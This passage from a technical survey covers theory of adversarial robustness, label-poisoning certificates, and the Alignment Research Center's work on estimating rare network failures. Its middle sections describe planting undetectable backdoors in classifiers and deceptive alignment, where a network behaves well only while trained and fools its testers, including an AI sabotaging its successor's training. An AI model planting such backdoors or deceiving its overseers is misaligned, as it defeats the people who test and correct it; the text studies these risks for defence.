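Another has a separate neuron for each example, which stays off until its coordinate exceeds one half:

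$$D(x)=\sum_{i\le100}\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)-\sum_{i>100}\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1).$$

Both networks give every positive example a score of 1 and every negative example a score of −1. Dividing the weights between the layers to minimize $\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$ gives a value of 20 for $A$ and about 447 for $D$. The value for $A$ is much smaller because each of its neurons is used for 100 examples. If the neurons have no biases, $A$ is also a stationary point of the margin problem.

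An attacker can exploit the same sharing. Starting from a positive example, the attacker subtracts 0.005 from each of the first 100 coordinates and adds 0.005 to each of the others, a change of length 0.07. The first sum in $A$ falls from 1 to 0.5, the second rises from 0 to 0.5, and the score drops to zero. In $D$, the same change leaves the 199 other neurons off and the score barely changes. No change shorter than 0.5 can bring the score in $D$ to zero.

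Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that when the training examples are nearly perpendicular, every stationary point of the margin problem for a two-layer ReLU network of any width is fragile at every training example. With $m$ inputs of length 1, reasonably balanced between the classes, a change of order $1/\sqrt m$ is enough to flip the classification of each one, but a network of the same kind exists that withstands changes of nearly a quarter of an input's length. The proof holds for any starting weights, as long as gradient flow eventually fits the data.

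The main restriction is on the size of the dataset. In the paper's units, where each of the $d$-dimensional inputs has length $\sqrt d$, the theorem requires

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3\left(\max_{i\ne j}|x_i\cdot x_j|+1\right)}.$$

For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 picture ($d=3{,}072$), the theorem covers up to 1,024 examples if they are exactly perpendicular, but only about eight if they point in random directions, because chance overlaps lower the limit. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version that limits only the number of examples with the lowest score, but nobody knows that number before training. In their experiments, the change the theorem describes still flipped the classification of almost all the examples in datasets much larger than $d$.

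### Accurate on new inputs but still fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed the limit on the dataset by replacing single examples with clusters. Each input is one of $k$ nearly perpendicular cluster centres plus Gaussian noise, and inputs in the same cluster share a label. With at least $k\ln^2 d$ training examples, every stationary point classifies new inputs accurately, but a change of order $1/\sqrt k$ times the length of a centre flips the classification of nearly all of them. Here too, there is a robust network, which withstands changes of an eighth of a centre's length.

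The fragility comes from training, not from the data. If the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and hard to fool. The theorem holds at every width, so adding parameters doesn't help, and a network large enough to satisfy Bubeck and Sellke's law can still end up fragile.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) explains the failure by tracking the weights throughout training, not just their final values. Gradient descent makes the neurons learn the average of the cluster centres in each class, as in $A$, rather than the individual centres. The network therefore never represents the cluster structure that would make it robust, even though that structure is present in the training data.

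These theorems are asymptotic, and their conditions are demanding at ordinary sizes. With exactly perpendicular centres and very tight clusters (noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ in each coordinate), the condition in Frei and colleagues' theorem allows only nine clusters for $d=3{,}072$. Then $1/\sqrt k$ is $1/3$, which is larger than the $1/8$ that the robust network is guaranteed to withstand, so the theorem doesn't separate the two. With a standard deviation of 1, even ten clusters would require $d$ to be about 52 million. The effect appears at much smaller sizes in experiments, so the theorems' conditions are probably much stronger than necessary.

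### A different activation function

If averaging causes the problem, one remedy is to make it expensive. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replaced the ReLU with a polynomial version. A neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$ contributes

$$v\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}.$$

For an input of length 1, this is the ordinary ReLU output multiplied by $\cos^{p-1}$ of the angle between $w$ and $x$. The neuron therefore responds much less to inputs that point away from $w$.

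In the example with 200 inputs, a neuron that averages 100 of them has a cosine of 0.1 with each. With $p=3$, its response is a hundred times weaker than a ReLU's, so it needs larger weights to compensate. This gives the averaging network a weight penalty of 2,000, compared with 200 for a network with one neuron per example and no biases. With an ordinary ReLU, the penalties are 20 and 200. The two networks have equal penalties at $p=2$, and above that value a preference for small weights favours the robust network, which has one neuron per example. Raising $p$ also weakens the attack. Adding 0.005 to each of 100 wrong coordinates contributes 0.5 to the opposing sum with a ReLU, but only about 0.00001 when each term is cubed.

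In 2024, Min and Vidal proved that the idealised network with one neuron per cluster is robust, but only conjectured that training would find it. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves the conjecture for $p>2$. When the clusters are small enough, gradient flow without adversarial examples produces a network that withstands changes of almost $\sqrt2/2\approx0.71$ at nearly every new input. No classifier can do better, because the centres of opposing clusters are only $\sqrt2$ apart. With 200 clusters, an averaging ReLU network fails at changes of 0.07, a tenth as large.

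This is a real guarantee before training, but it holds only under these conditions:

- The cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and of equal length, and every cluster supplies the same number of training examples.
- Training uses gradient flow on a squared loss and stops within a certain window of time.
- Every cluster has at least one neuron that starts out clearly closer to its centre than to any other centre of the same class. Random starting weights don't satisfy this in high dimensions, where a neuron is almost equally far from all the centres.
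- The starting weights are extremely small. Ignoring constants, their scale is $\alpha^{8K}$, where $K$ is the number of clusters and $\alpha$ measures their spread.

For ten clusters with a spread of 0.1, the last condition gives a scale of about $10^{-80}$. Min and Vidal used $10^{-7}$ and random starting directions in their experiment with those values, and training still found the robust solution. In another experiment, with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, an ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer version and a network with a different standard activation all failed to become robust. The choice of activation seems to matter, even though the proof covers a much narrower case than the experiments.

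### Two neurons and two examples

Even when the final direction is robust, training may take too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network with one input and two neurons:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x+b_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2x+b_2).$$

A one-dimensional classification problem has two training examples, a negative one at $x=-1$ and a positive one at $x=1$. The most robust decision threshold is halfway between them, at 0, which leaves a margin of 1 on each side. Gradient flow provably converges to this threshold once it has classified both examples correctly.

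To see how long this takes, start with $w_1=3$, $w_2=-1$ and both biases at zero. Each neuron is then active on only one of the examples. Let $u_1=w_1+b_1$ be the first neuron's output at $x=1$, and $u_2=b_2-w_2$ the second's output at $x=-1$. With the loss $e^{-yf(x)}$ averaged over the two examples, each output grows at a rate of $e^{-u}$. If $\tau$ is the training time (the number of steps times the learning rate), the solution is

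$$u_1=\ln(e^3+\tau),\qquad u_2=\ln(e+\tau).$$

The weight and bias of the first neuron always increase by equal amounts, so $w_1-b_1$ stays at 3. In the second neuron the bias rises as fast as the weight falls, so $w_2+b_2$ stays at −1. The score is zero at

$$x^*=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}=\frac{1+\tfrac12(u_2-u_1)}{2+\tfrac12(u_1+u_2)}\approx\frac{1}{2+\ln\tau},$$

where the approximation holds for large $\tau$.

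| Training time $\tau$ | Threshold $x^*$ | Distance to the nearer example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 1 million | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1 billion | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The threshold starts in the ideal place, and training moves it away. The second neuron begins with the weaker score, so its bias grows faster and pushes the threshold towards the positive example. Once the two neurons are growing at the same rate, the difference between their biases stays fixed, and the threshold returns only because the weights in the denominator keep growing, which they do logarithmically. For the threshold to come within 0.01 of zero, $\ln\tau$ would have to reach 98, a training time of about $4\times10^{42}$.

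Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that, for ordinary gradient descent from almost every starting point that classifies both examples correctly, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the number of steps. Once this pattern has set in, going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the error. They also trained the network 10,000 times from standard random weights. In about a quarter of the runs, it learned to classify both examples correctly. In a tenth of those, the fixed difference between the biases was at least as large as in the example above.

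Even at its worst, the network in the table keeps 86% of the ideal margin, so none of this makes it fragile. The result matters because a theorem about where training ends up may not describe any network that somebody could produce. Smorodinsky and colleagues think that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow pair of neurons could form inside them. That is plausible but unproved, since other neurons might correct the error. Faster methods for linear classifiers enlarge the steps as the loss falls, but in a ReLU network such steps could overshoot and switch neurons off permanently.

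By contrast, anyone can calculate $x^*$ from the finished weights with two subtractions and a division. This gives the exact radius no matter when training stopped.

### Certificates against corrupted labels

The neural tangent kernel also gives a more practical guarantee before training, against an attacker who changes labels in the training data. The voting certificates described earlier, which cover ensembles with a separate model trained on each shard, assume that one changed example is enough to flip a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each vote.

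An infinitely wide network trained with a suitable loss makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a classical classifier, that uses the network's tangent kernel $K$. In general, changing one label alters how much weight the classifier gives to all the other examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues prove that this stops happening if the penalty on errors is small enough. Every example then has equal weight, and the prediction for a new input $x$ is simply

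$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i y_i\,K(x_i,x)\Big).$$

Suppose six training examples contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, −2 and −1 to a prediction, which depends on the sign of their total, 9. Changing an example's label reverses the sign of its contribution. An attacker does best to change the label of the largest first, which lowers the total to 1. Changing the label of one of the 3s then lowers it to −5. The prediction therefore survives any one changed label but not every pair. This certificate is exact, and a computer can find it quickly for any number of examples. An earlier exact method becomes intractable beyond a few hundred examples.

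On CIFAR-10, a single network of this kind kept some certified accuracy with up to 1,000 changed labels (2% of the training set), while the earlier voting method certified nothing beyond 500. The kernel also improves voting. With a related type of training and only 10 shards, the prediction for the median correctly classified test picture could withstand 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 shards. On handwritten digits, the medians were 356 with 12 shards and 82 with 1,200.

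For the CIFAR-10 figures, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, which can compute only linear functions of its input. Its inputs were features from an ordinary network that someone else had already trained on the pictures without their labels. The certificate therefore covers, in effect, a linear classifier added to that trained network. An attacker might be able to affect the features by changing the pictures, but not by changing the labels.

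For a network of finite width $w$, the difference from the kernel's prediction is with high probability at most of order $\ln w/\sqrt w$, which is 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. A certifier could in principle require extra margin to cover this difference, as Murray's does for rounding errors, but it would need the constant factor, which the bound omits. Until that constant is known, the certificate is exact only in the limit of infinite width. The bound also applies only to the lazy regime described in the previous section.

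### Adversarial training in high dimensions

Theorists can also predict the outcome of adversarial training, at least for models with a single list of weights $w$. In these models the worst attack has a simple formula. If the model predicts $w\cdot x$, the right answer is $y$, and the attacker can move $x$ by a distance of up to $\delta$, then the worst squared error is

$$\tfrac12\big(|r|+\delta\|w\|\big)^2,\qquad r=w\cdot x-y.$$

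In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) analyses models of this kind trained on data from two Gaussian clusters, with a fresh example at every step. When the inputs have many dimensions, the random effects of individual examples nearly cancel, and the average loss under attack closely follows the solution of a system of differential equations. For inputs of dimension $d$, the gap between the loss and that solution is at most of order $d^{-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. Somebody who knows the clusters, the starting weights and the learning rate can therefore compute the whole loss curve without training anything.

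For ordinary least squares without noise in the labels, a suitable constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the best solution, but Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees this under attack. The formula suggests that this is because the attacker still causes an error of $\delta\|w\|$ even when the weights are exactly right and $r=0$, so each new example still changes the weights. Multiplying out the square also produces a penalty on the size of the weights that depends on the current error. Sabelli shows that adversarial training here behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary training with a learning rate and a weight penalty that adapt during training.

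*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a related result for a simplified transformer in which only one matrix, in the last layer, is trained. Assuming that matrix stays bounded during training, gradient flow approaches the best achievable robustness as the data grow.

Each input in these averages faces its worst attack, but a prediction about an average doesn't certify any particular input.

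### From clusters to practical networks

In practice, a single small change can often fool a network on many different inputs, and a change designed for one network often fools another. Both facts follow from the proofs of the fragility theorems by Vardi, Frei and their colleagues, in which the harmful change depends only on the data. This is good evidence that averaging is part of the explanation, but probably not all of it, since other theorists have proved that many networks with purely random weights also have adversarial examples.

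Min and Vidal tested their activation on real images by training two-layer networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and to sort photographs into ten arbitrary groups using features from a large pretrained network. In both tasks, higher values of $p$ made the network harder to attack without reducing its ordinary accuracy. The theory would require neurons in the digit experiment to learn individual digits, but they didn't, so the improvement must have some other cause. Min and Vidal suspect that the network keeps more distinct features. They also measured robustness using attacks rather than certificates.

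The theorems leave out much of what engineers do. The fragility proofs cover two-layer networks trained until the direction of their weights settles. Engineers train deeper networks, usually stop much earlier, and often use Adam, whose implicit bias may differ from that of plain gradient descent. The guarantees of robustness also require knowing how the data are distributed. Engineers can check whether artificial clusters are perpendicular, but nobody has a comparable description of all the photographs a network might receive.

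Experiments on a practical network also suggest that longer training does not always improve robustness. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, studied natural corruptions such as noise, blur and changes in contrast, and found that the first layers of image classifiers respond most consistently to clean and corrupted versions of a picture early in training. This consistency then fades. Freezing those layers early raised the accuracy of a 50-layer network on corrupted ImageNet pictures from 39.2% to 42.5%. Restoring their earlier weights later in training raised it to 43.1%.

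This is consistent with the margin theorems, which concern deliberate attacks on much simpler networks. But those theorems didn't predict the effect, and an engineer can't use them to decide when to freeze a layer. Yang and colleagues chose the moment by measuring the network's features during training.

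## Does a guarantee require watching the network as it is trained?

Researchers can certify a finished network without watching its training. But they may need to watch the training if the guarantee must also cover weights arranged to hide what they do, because there are good reasons to think that no practical inspection could uncover the hidden behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical work on AI alignment, therefore wants to follow a network through training and use what ARC learns to estimate how often the network will fail. So far its methods work well mainly on untrained networks.

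### Weights that hide what they do

Cryptographers study ways to rewrite a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how. With one kind of rewriting, called indistinguishability obfuscation, no efficient procedure can tell which of two programs an obfuscated copy came from, provided the two are the same size and compute the same function. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe this is possible. A neural network is also a program, so somebody could in principle obfuscate its weights.

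*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for classifiers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one. The trainer can then change the classifier's answer on any input by altering that input very slightly. For some simple training methods, the two classifiers are indistinguishable even if the tester has the weights and the training data.

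In their example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has kept back, but this won't reveal that the company can get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

Valid certificates still hold under the theorem. If a sound verifier has proved that no change shorter than 0.14 can flip a prediction, then no backdoor can flip it with a change that short, whoever trained the network. The theorem limits how often an efficient verifier can succeed. Suppose an honest training method produces perfectly robust networks, and a dishonest trainer can imitate them with undetectable backdoored ones. An efficient verifier that certified the honest networks would have to reject the backdoored ones, so it would tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out. Every efficient verifier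 must therefore fail on the robust networks too. Conversely, if an efficient verifier can certify the networks that a training method produces, as with orthogonal layers, that method can't have undetectable backdoors that work within the certified radius.

Goldwasser and colleagues also consider remedies that don't depend on finding the backdoor. The trainer could supply a cryptographic proof of having run the agreed training procedure correctly, including its random choices. This would let the bank check the training without observing it. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than honest training, and the proof doesn't help a customer who is paying for the trainer's expertise and hasn't specified a procedure. Randomized smoothing can neutralise a backdoor if the customer knows how large the backdoor's changes can be. A few extra steps of gradient descent may leave the backdoor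 intact.

### Would ordinary training produce such weights?

The theorem is about a trainer who sets out to deceive, not about ordinary gradient descent. Nobody appears to have shown that ordinary training produces weights that are obfuscated in the cryptographic sense. Researchers have also found readable structure in many trained networks, which suggests that their weights aren't fully obfuscated. Size and complexity alone may explain why large networks are hard to understand.

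ARC is more cautious because training selects weights whose outputs look good to people, which might produce a network that fools them. Its main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well only because it is being trained. Such a network could pass every test on inputs like the training data without using any cryptography. ARC also lists the risk that a model sabotages the training of its successor, in which case the dishonest trainer would be an AI system. ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case, and believes that such methods have to monitor training.

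There is little evidence that obfuscation is a problem for developers who trained a network honestly. It is a more practical concern for anyone who downloads weights from a stranger.

### Proofs built from reverse-engineered circuits

If a network's trained weights contain all the information a guarantee needs, understanding how they work should make it easier to prove things about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, each with one attention layer and trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the transformers are right 99.92% of the time.

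All of the networks use the same method, attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so a number that is five higher gets about 480 times as much. Gross and colleagues used this description to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
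|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the structure of the attention layer | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first proof treats the network as a black box and checks all 16.8 million inputs. The second relies on a property of this architecture. If a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The third groups together all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them, instead of checking each one separately.

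The difference between the last two rows comes from the problem that makes interval bounds loose. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the number $y$:

$$h(x,y,z)=f(x,y)+g(y,z).$$

As with intervals, minimising each part separately is fast but may use a different value of $y$ in each. If $g$ depends mostly on $y$, averaging $g$ over $z$ and moving that average into the first part helps, because only the small remainder of $g$ is then minimised separately. Using this trick in several places doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

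Better understanding therefore gave much shorter proofs, but the bounds were looser because the description of the network wasn't exact. Among proofs of the same type, the bounds were tighter for networks that matched the description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to judge how accurate and simple an explanation of a network is.

These proofs cover every input, but they bound only the average accuracy. A network with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the possible sequences, and an attacker could choose one of those.

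The main obstacle to guarantees for larger networks is small errors with no apparent pattern. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's tables of weights separately and allowed for the worst possible combination of errors. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. In a deeper network, such errors could build up from layer to layer.

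Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use verification to check the explanation itself. The explanation is a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. They run the circuit and the whole network on the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a region. Circuits found by the usual method, which checks only sample inputs, passed this test between 9.5% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Circuits found with the verifier always passed and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the usual method.

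Neither approach requires any record of training. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that both still work only on small models.

### Best guesses instead of proofs

ARC helped fund the work on compact proofs but doubts that proofs will ever scale to large networks. The reason, given in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways that make no difference in practice. Proving that parts don't interact in some harmful way is often much harder than seeing that there is no reason they should.

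A heuristic explanation gives a best guess by assuming that there is no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. For example, we can estimate that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros by treating the digits as random. Discovering more structure can overturn such a guess, but not a correct proof. For the transformers that pick the largest number, ARC approximated the errors instead of bounding them and got much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But the estimate could be too high, so unlike 95.3%, it isn't a guarantee.

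ARC measures how good an explanation is by adding up the luck it leaves unexplained, in bits. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. With no explanation, this is as surprising as correctly predicting 256 coin flips, which is 256 bits of luck.

It helps to notice that the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Noticing this costs one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. The total surprise is now

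$$1+256\log_2\frac{1}{0.75}\approx107\text{ bits}.$$

One half of the circuit is the negation of the other, so one of them is always true. Checking this takes 23 bits, one for each gate or pair of gates that had to match, and leaves nothing unexplained. This explanation happens to be a proof, but other explanations don't have to be.

ARC hopes to find such explanations automatically, by adjusting their details with gradient descent to minimize the total surprise. It expects to do this while the network trains, partly so that the explanation also accounts for any backdoors.

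### The matching sampling principle

ARC's goal is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to show up in tests. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true of its output, and each is true once in a million inputs. If an explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

$$10^{-6}\times10^{-6}\times10^{-6}=10^{-18}.$$

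According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, estimating this takes about three million samples, roughly a million for each condition. Waiting for a catastrophe to occur would take about $10^{18}$ samples.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that something similar is possible for every network. If we run a network on $N$ random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. The conjecture is that for every architecture there is an estimator $G$, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$ an explanation $\pi$ of at most about the same length, so that in the time of $N$ runs

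$$\mathbb E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c)-\mathbb E_x f_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\le\frac1N\,\mathbb E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x f_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

Here $c$ is a randomly chosen question about the network, such as how it behaves in a particular context. Without $c$, the explanation could contain the answer.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC admits it can't define precisely. Roughly, the estimator must never extrapolate from the inputs it has checked to those it hasn't. Suppose the known structure of a network with $n$-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but 100 trial inputs all give 1. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because it counts the 100 results and keeps the original estimate of 0 for all the other inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the estimator needs that explanation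 to give the right answer. This requirement is meant to deal with deceptive networks, which look good on exactly the inputs that people check.

The principle would be useless if nobody could find the explanations, so ARC has a version in which a second procedure runs alongside training, uses the same random choices and records structure as it forms. This procedure may take about as long as training, which would roughly double the computation. Unlike learning mechanics, which looks for laws that apply to many training runs, this approach would need a record of only one.

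The explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only the estimator has to be able to use it.

### A speed-up on random networks

ARC has made the most progress on networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to explain. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of a particular feed-forward network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs without running it.

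A network with one hidden layer shows how this is possible:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables. The number entering the first ReLU is also normal, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The average of the ReLU of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the average output is exactly

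$$\frac{5-1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx1.596.$$

Sampling would need about 70,000 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

With more layers the calculation is no longer exact, because the outputs of the ReLUs aren't normal. But each neuron in a wide random network adds up many small and nearly unrelated contributions, so its input is still close to normal. Wu and colleagues use cumulants to describe how the input's distribution differs from a normal one. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones are zero for a normal distribution. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. If it tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a network of width $n$, the average squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$.

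Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs for a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, and each run takes about $n^2$ operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm is faster by a factor of the width:

$$\text{sampling: }\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{cumulants: }\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activations instead of ReLUs, and an $\varepsilon^2$ no larger than about $1/n^2$. The error is an average over random weights, so the estimate for a particular network can be worse.

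The experiments used ReLUs. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the computation for the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000. With eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

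The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, and estimated how often that happens. With 5,695 samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. For about the same computation, the new method had a typical error of less than 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, which have only about a 1% chance of appearing among the samples.

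### Why trained networks are harder

The method depends on the weights being random, because it starts from normal distributions and tracks only the simplest departures from them. Training can make much more complicated relationships important. Suppose two neurons each output +1 or −1 at random, and a third always outputs their product. Any two of the three are unrelated, so an estimator that tracks only pairs would estimate that the product of all three averages 0, but it is always 1. A network can contain relationships among many more neurons, and there are too many possible combinations to track.

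ARC wants to use the record of training to identify the combinations that matter. It compares the problem to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case because every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of gradient descent, which ARC expects to be much harder. It has made some progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final layer is trained.

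ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how far away this still was in January 2026. Some of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC more or less fully understood two of these, with 10 and 32 parameters. The smaller one makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs, and a few calculations on its weights predict that rate. In a network with 432 parameters, ARC found several neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, but most of the others had too many connections to make sense of. ARC wrote that matching the accuracy of sampling on this network would be a major research breakthrough.

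### Mechanistic training

If such estimates worked on trained networks, developers could also use them for training. Mechanistic training would estimate the average loss from the weights and apply gradient descent to that estimate, instead of to the loss on sampled examples.

This would matter most for rare disasters. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a billion and a loss of a billion. It adds 1 to the average loss, which could be more than everything else combined. But a training run on ten million examples has a 1% chance of including the event. In the other 99% of runs, training does nothing to prevent it. A good mechanistic estimate would include the danger from the start, even if the event never appeared in training.

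Wu and colleagues tried a small version, in which a network of width 8 learned to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may have become less accurate once the weights were no longer random.

Mechanistic training also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which is available for a board game but not for a chatbot. ARC plans to learn the distribution of real inputs from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically. It reasons that training may have shaped the network to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped real-world data to do so.

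### Objections and replies

Critics point out that some of a network's behavior can't be explained from the network alone. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so anyone explaining the network has to take this link as given. But if they can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked, they will miss deception. ARC answers that only facts about the data may go unexplained, and that its methods should favor simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple, whereas a claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. This distinction is reasonable, but ARC hasn't yet tested it on a trained network.

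A related worry is that the search for explanations would waste effort. A network might learn that apples fall and that the moon orbits the earth without learning that gravity explains both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could then use all its resources rediscovering physics and never reach the part of the network that matters for safety. ARC used to think it would have to decide which facts were worth the effort. It now wants a single explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure produced by training. The estimator would work out the unstructured details with extra computing time. This avoids the choice but makes the task considerably more ambitious.

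Others doubt that every pattern in a network has an explanation that anyone could find. ARC points to mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern they found. It is less confident that finding an explanation will take about as much work as finding the pattern did, and its director puts the probability of that below 50%. ARC also concedes that it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of turning structure into useful advice for an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

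Critics also argue that even a perfect estimator would need a definition of catastrophe, and that one can't be derived from the weights. ARC largely agrees, and calls this specification problem the most neglected part of its programme. It suggests asking questions with observable answers, such as how likely an investigation would be to find something badly wrong, though this would still miss a disaster that the investigators couldn't recognise.

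For robustness, the more basic difficulty is that a heuristic estimate can be wrong without any sign of error. If the record of training misses the structure behind a rare failure, the estimator will treat that structure as absent and may give too low a probability of failure. ARC replies that a solution to the version of the problem that follows training would come with a proof that it is accurate on average over the random choices made in training. But that proof would assume an accurate record. ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to check the explanation, so a customer who receives both the weights and the explanation from a dishonest trainer would be no safer than the bank.

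## Can networks be trained without gradient descent, and would that make guarantees easier?

Researchers can train neural networks without backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, and have fine-tuned language models with up to 175 billion parameters this way. But most of the alternatives still follow a gradient, exactly or approximately, so predicting what the networks will learn is about as hard as before. A few methods provably find the best fit to the training data, but a network with the best fit can still be fragile.

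### Backpropagation and gradient descent

Backpropagation is one way to find the direction in which gradient descent moves the weights. It runs the network forwards, stores every layer's outputs, and works backwards from the error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

The two-weight network $f(x)=b\,a\,x$ from an earlier section has loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$. At $a=0.5$ and $b=1$, backpropagation gives a slope of −0.5 for $a$ and −0.25 for $b$. We could instead raise $a$ by 0.001, run the network again and see that the loss falls by 0.0004995, a slope of −0.4995. Gradient descent with these measured slopes would produce almost the same network. But each step needs an extra run for every weight, or a billion extra runs for a billion weights.

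The usual reasons for replacing backpropagation are unrelated to guarantees. One is that it needs a lot of memory. According to *FZOO* (2025), training with backpropagation and Adam can take more than ten times as much memory as running the model, reaching 633 gigabytes for a language model with 30 billion parameters. Another is that brains don't seem to learn this way. Some researchers also want to train analog hardware, which could use much less energy than digital chips.

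### Learning from loss values alone

The cheapest alternative measures the slope in one random direction at a time. It draws a list $\epsilon$ of standard normal numbers, one per weight, and runs the network twice:

$$g=\frac{L(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)-L(\theta-\sigma\epsilon)}{2\sigma}\,\epsilon,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,g.$$

This two-point method saves a lot of memory because it doesn't need to store the layers' outputs. *DistZO2* (2025) reports that an earlier system, ZO2, could fine-tune models with up to 175 billion parameters using 18 gigabytes of graphics memory. ZO2 keeps the weights in ordinary memory and sends them to the graphics processor as needed. But a single random direction gives little information about the gradient, so such methods usually need tens of times more steps.

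Evolution strategies try many random changes before each step. They score $N$ altered copies of the model and move the weights towards the changes that did best:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat r_n\,\epsilon_n,$$

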